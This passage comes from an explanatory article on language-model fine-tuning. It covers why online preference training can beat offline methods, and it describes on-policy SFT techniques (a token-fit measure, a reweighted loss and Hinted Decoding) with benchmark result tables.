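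They favour an explanation based on verifying being easier than generating. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of preferences may be enough to learn the simple rule but not the complicated behaviour. RL then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all policies.

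If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. With summaries of only two words, further online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a particular human summary, so judging required knowing that summary, which is also enough to write it. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

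Both tests are strong evidence that the reward contributes something the source of the data can't explain, because the benefit nearly vanished even though the model still sampled its own answers. Another experiment suggests that the source of the data also has some effect. When the original pairs also came from the starting SFT model, the first round of online training did no better than DPO. A round on samples from the improved DPO model did help, which fits the finding that stored data become outdated as the model changes.

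The argument is about learning a new task from preferences, so it does not conflict with the experiments on forgetting. The puzzle is also greatest when the reward model is trained on the same data. Running tests on newly written code, by contrast, supplies information that was not in that data.

### Making SFT data resemble the model's own writing

If the source of the data causes much of SFT's damage, developers could keep the SFT loss and change the text. Zhang and colleagues start with a measure of how well a stored token fits the model:

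$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(x_t) + H[p_t],$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token, $x_t$ is the stored token and $H$ is the entropy. The measure compares how surprising the token is with how surprising the model's own choices would be on average at that point. For text that the model wrote itself, the average is zero. For text from another source, the paper gives the average as the negative of the KL divergence between the source's next-token distribution and the model's, but that holds only if the two distributions have the same entropy. A source that always wrote the model's favourite token would score zero or higher. In their data, most tokens fitted well, and a few very surprising ones made a text foreign to the model.

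Their modified loss multiplies the ordinary loss for each token by $p_t(x_t)^{\gamma_t}$, with $\gamma_t = e^{-\varphi_t}$. Some examples show how this differs from DFT's weight, $p_t(x_t)$:

| Stored token | $\varphi$ | Weight in DFT | Weight in the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.01, another token has 0.99 | −4.55 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| Probability 0.01, as do 99 other tokens | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
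| Probability 0.5, 50 other tokens have 0.01 each | 1.96 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

With the new loss, the model learns much more from a token that stands out among many alternatives. It still learns almost nothing from the token in the middle row, even though the model might have written that token itself.

The other method, Hinted Decoding, rewrites the data. The model computes two distributions for each next token, one from the question alone and one with the reference answer also in the prompt, and chooses the token using a weighted average of their logarithms. The second distribution has the most influence where it puts nearly all its probability on one token, as at a decisive step in a calculation, and the first has the most where the second is spread out, often because the choice affects only style.

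After reasoning with the hint, the model writes its final answer without it, so a mistake in the reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, which a check can catch. In the experiments, the model first tried each problem once by itself, and the researchers used hints only on the problems it failed.

They trained three models with 7 billion parameters each on the same mathematics problems, tuning the learning rate for each method. Each cell gives the average score on competition mathematics, then the average score on general reasoning. The reasoning model is a version of Qwen that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

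| Training | Base | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.06 / 48.28 | 33.48 / 61.80 | 43.59 / 59.38 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 23.93 / 52.10 | 30.07 / 59.93 | 39.43 / 58.28 |
| DFT on the same solutions | 17.09 / 51.93 | 30.22 / 56.08 | 39.52 / 57.39 |
| SFT on the best of 16 own answers | 23.62 / 47.43 | 34.19 / 60.43 | 42.68 / 59.42 |
| SFT on rewritten data | 25.54 / 52.94 | 36.63 / 60.30 | 44.63 / 60.16 |
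| New loss on rewritten data | 27.37 / 53.34 | 36.21 / 60.41 | 43.83 / 59.95 |

The clearest evidence about the source of the data comes from the instruct model. With the same loss and problems, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered its mathematics score by 3.4 points, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it by 3.2. Unchecked solutions can't explain the drop, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions had also passed a check for correctness. DFT, which changes only the loss, did not prevent the harm. SFT on the rewritten data still caused some forgetting, lowering the instruct model's general reasoning score by 1.5 points.

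*Towards On-Policy SFT* describes its approach as better than offline methods such as DPO in the preprint abstract, but as on par with them in the ICML 2026 abstract. The approach scored modestly higher on most tests but not all. For the instruct model, preparing the data and training took about 140 GPU-hours, compared with 33 for ordinary SFT and 191 for SFT on the best of 16 answers.

The result depends on how the two distributions are combined. With a fixed mixture, the instruct model's mathematics score was between 33.15 and 34.04, about the same as before training. Asking the model to rewrite the reference answer in its own style gave 35.09. The rewritten text may look to a person like the model's own writing, but the measure $\varphi$ still separates it from what the model would have written without help. Text from Hinted Decoding is also only partly on-policy, because the reference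 answer supplies the steps that the model could not find for itself.
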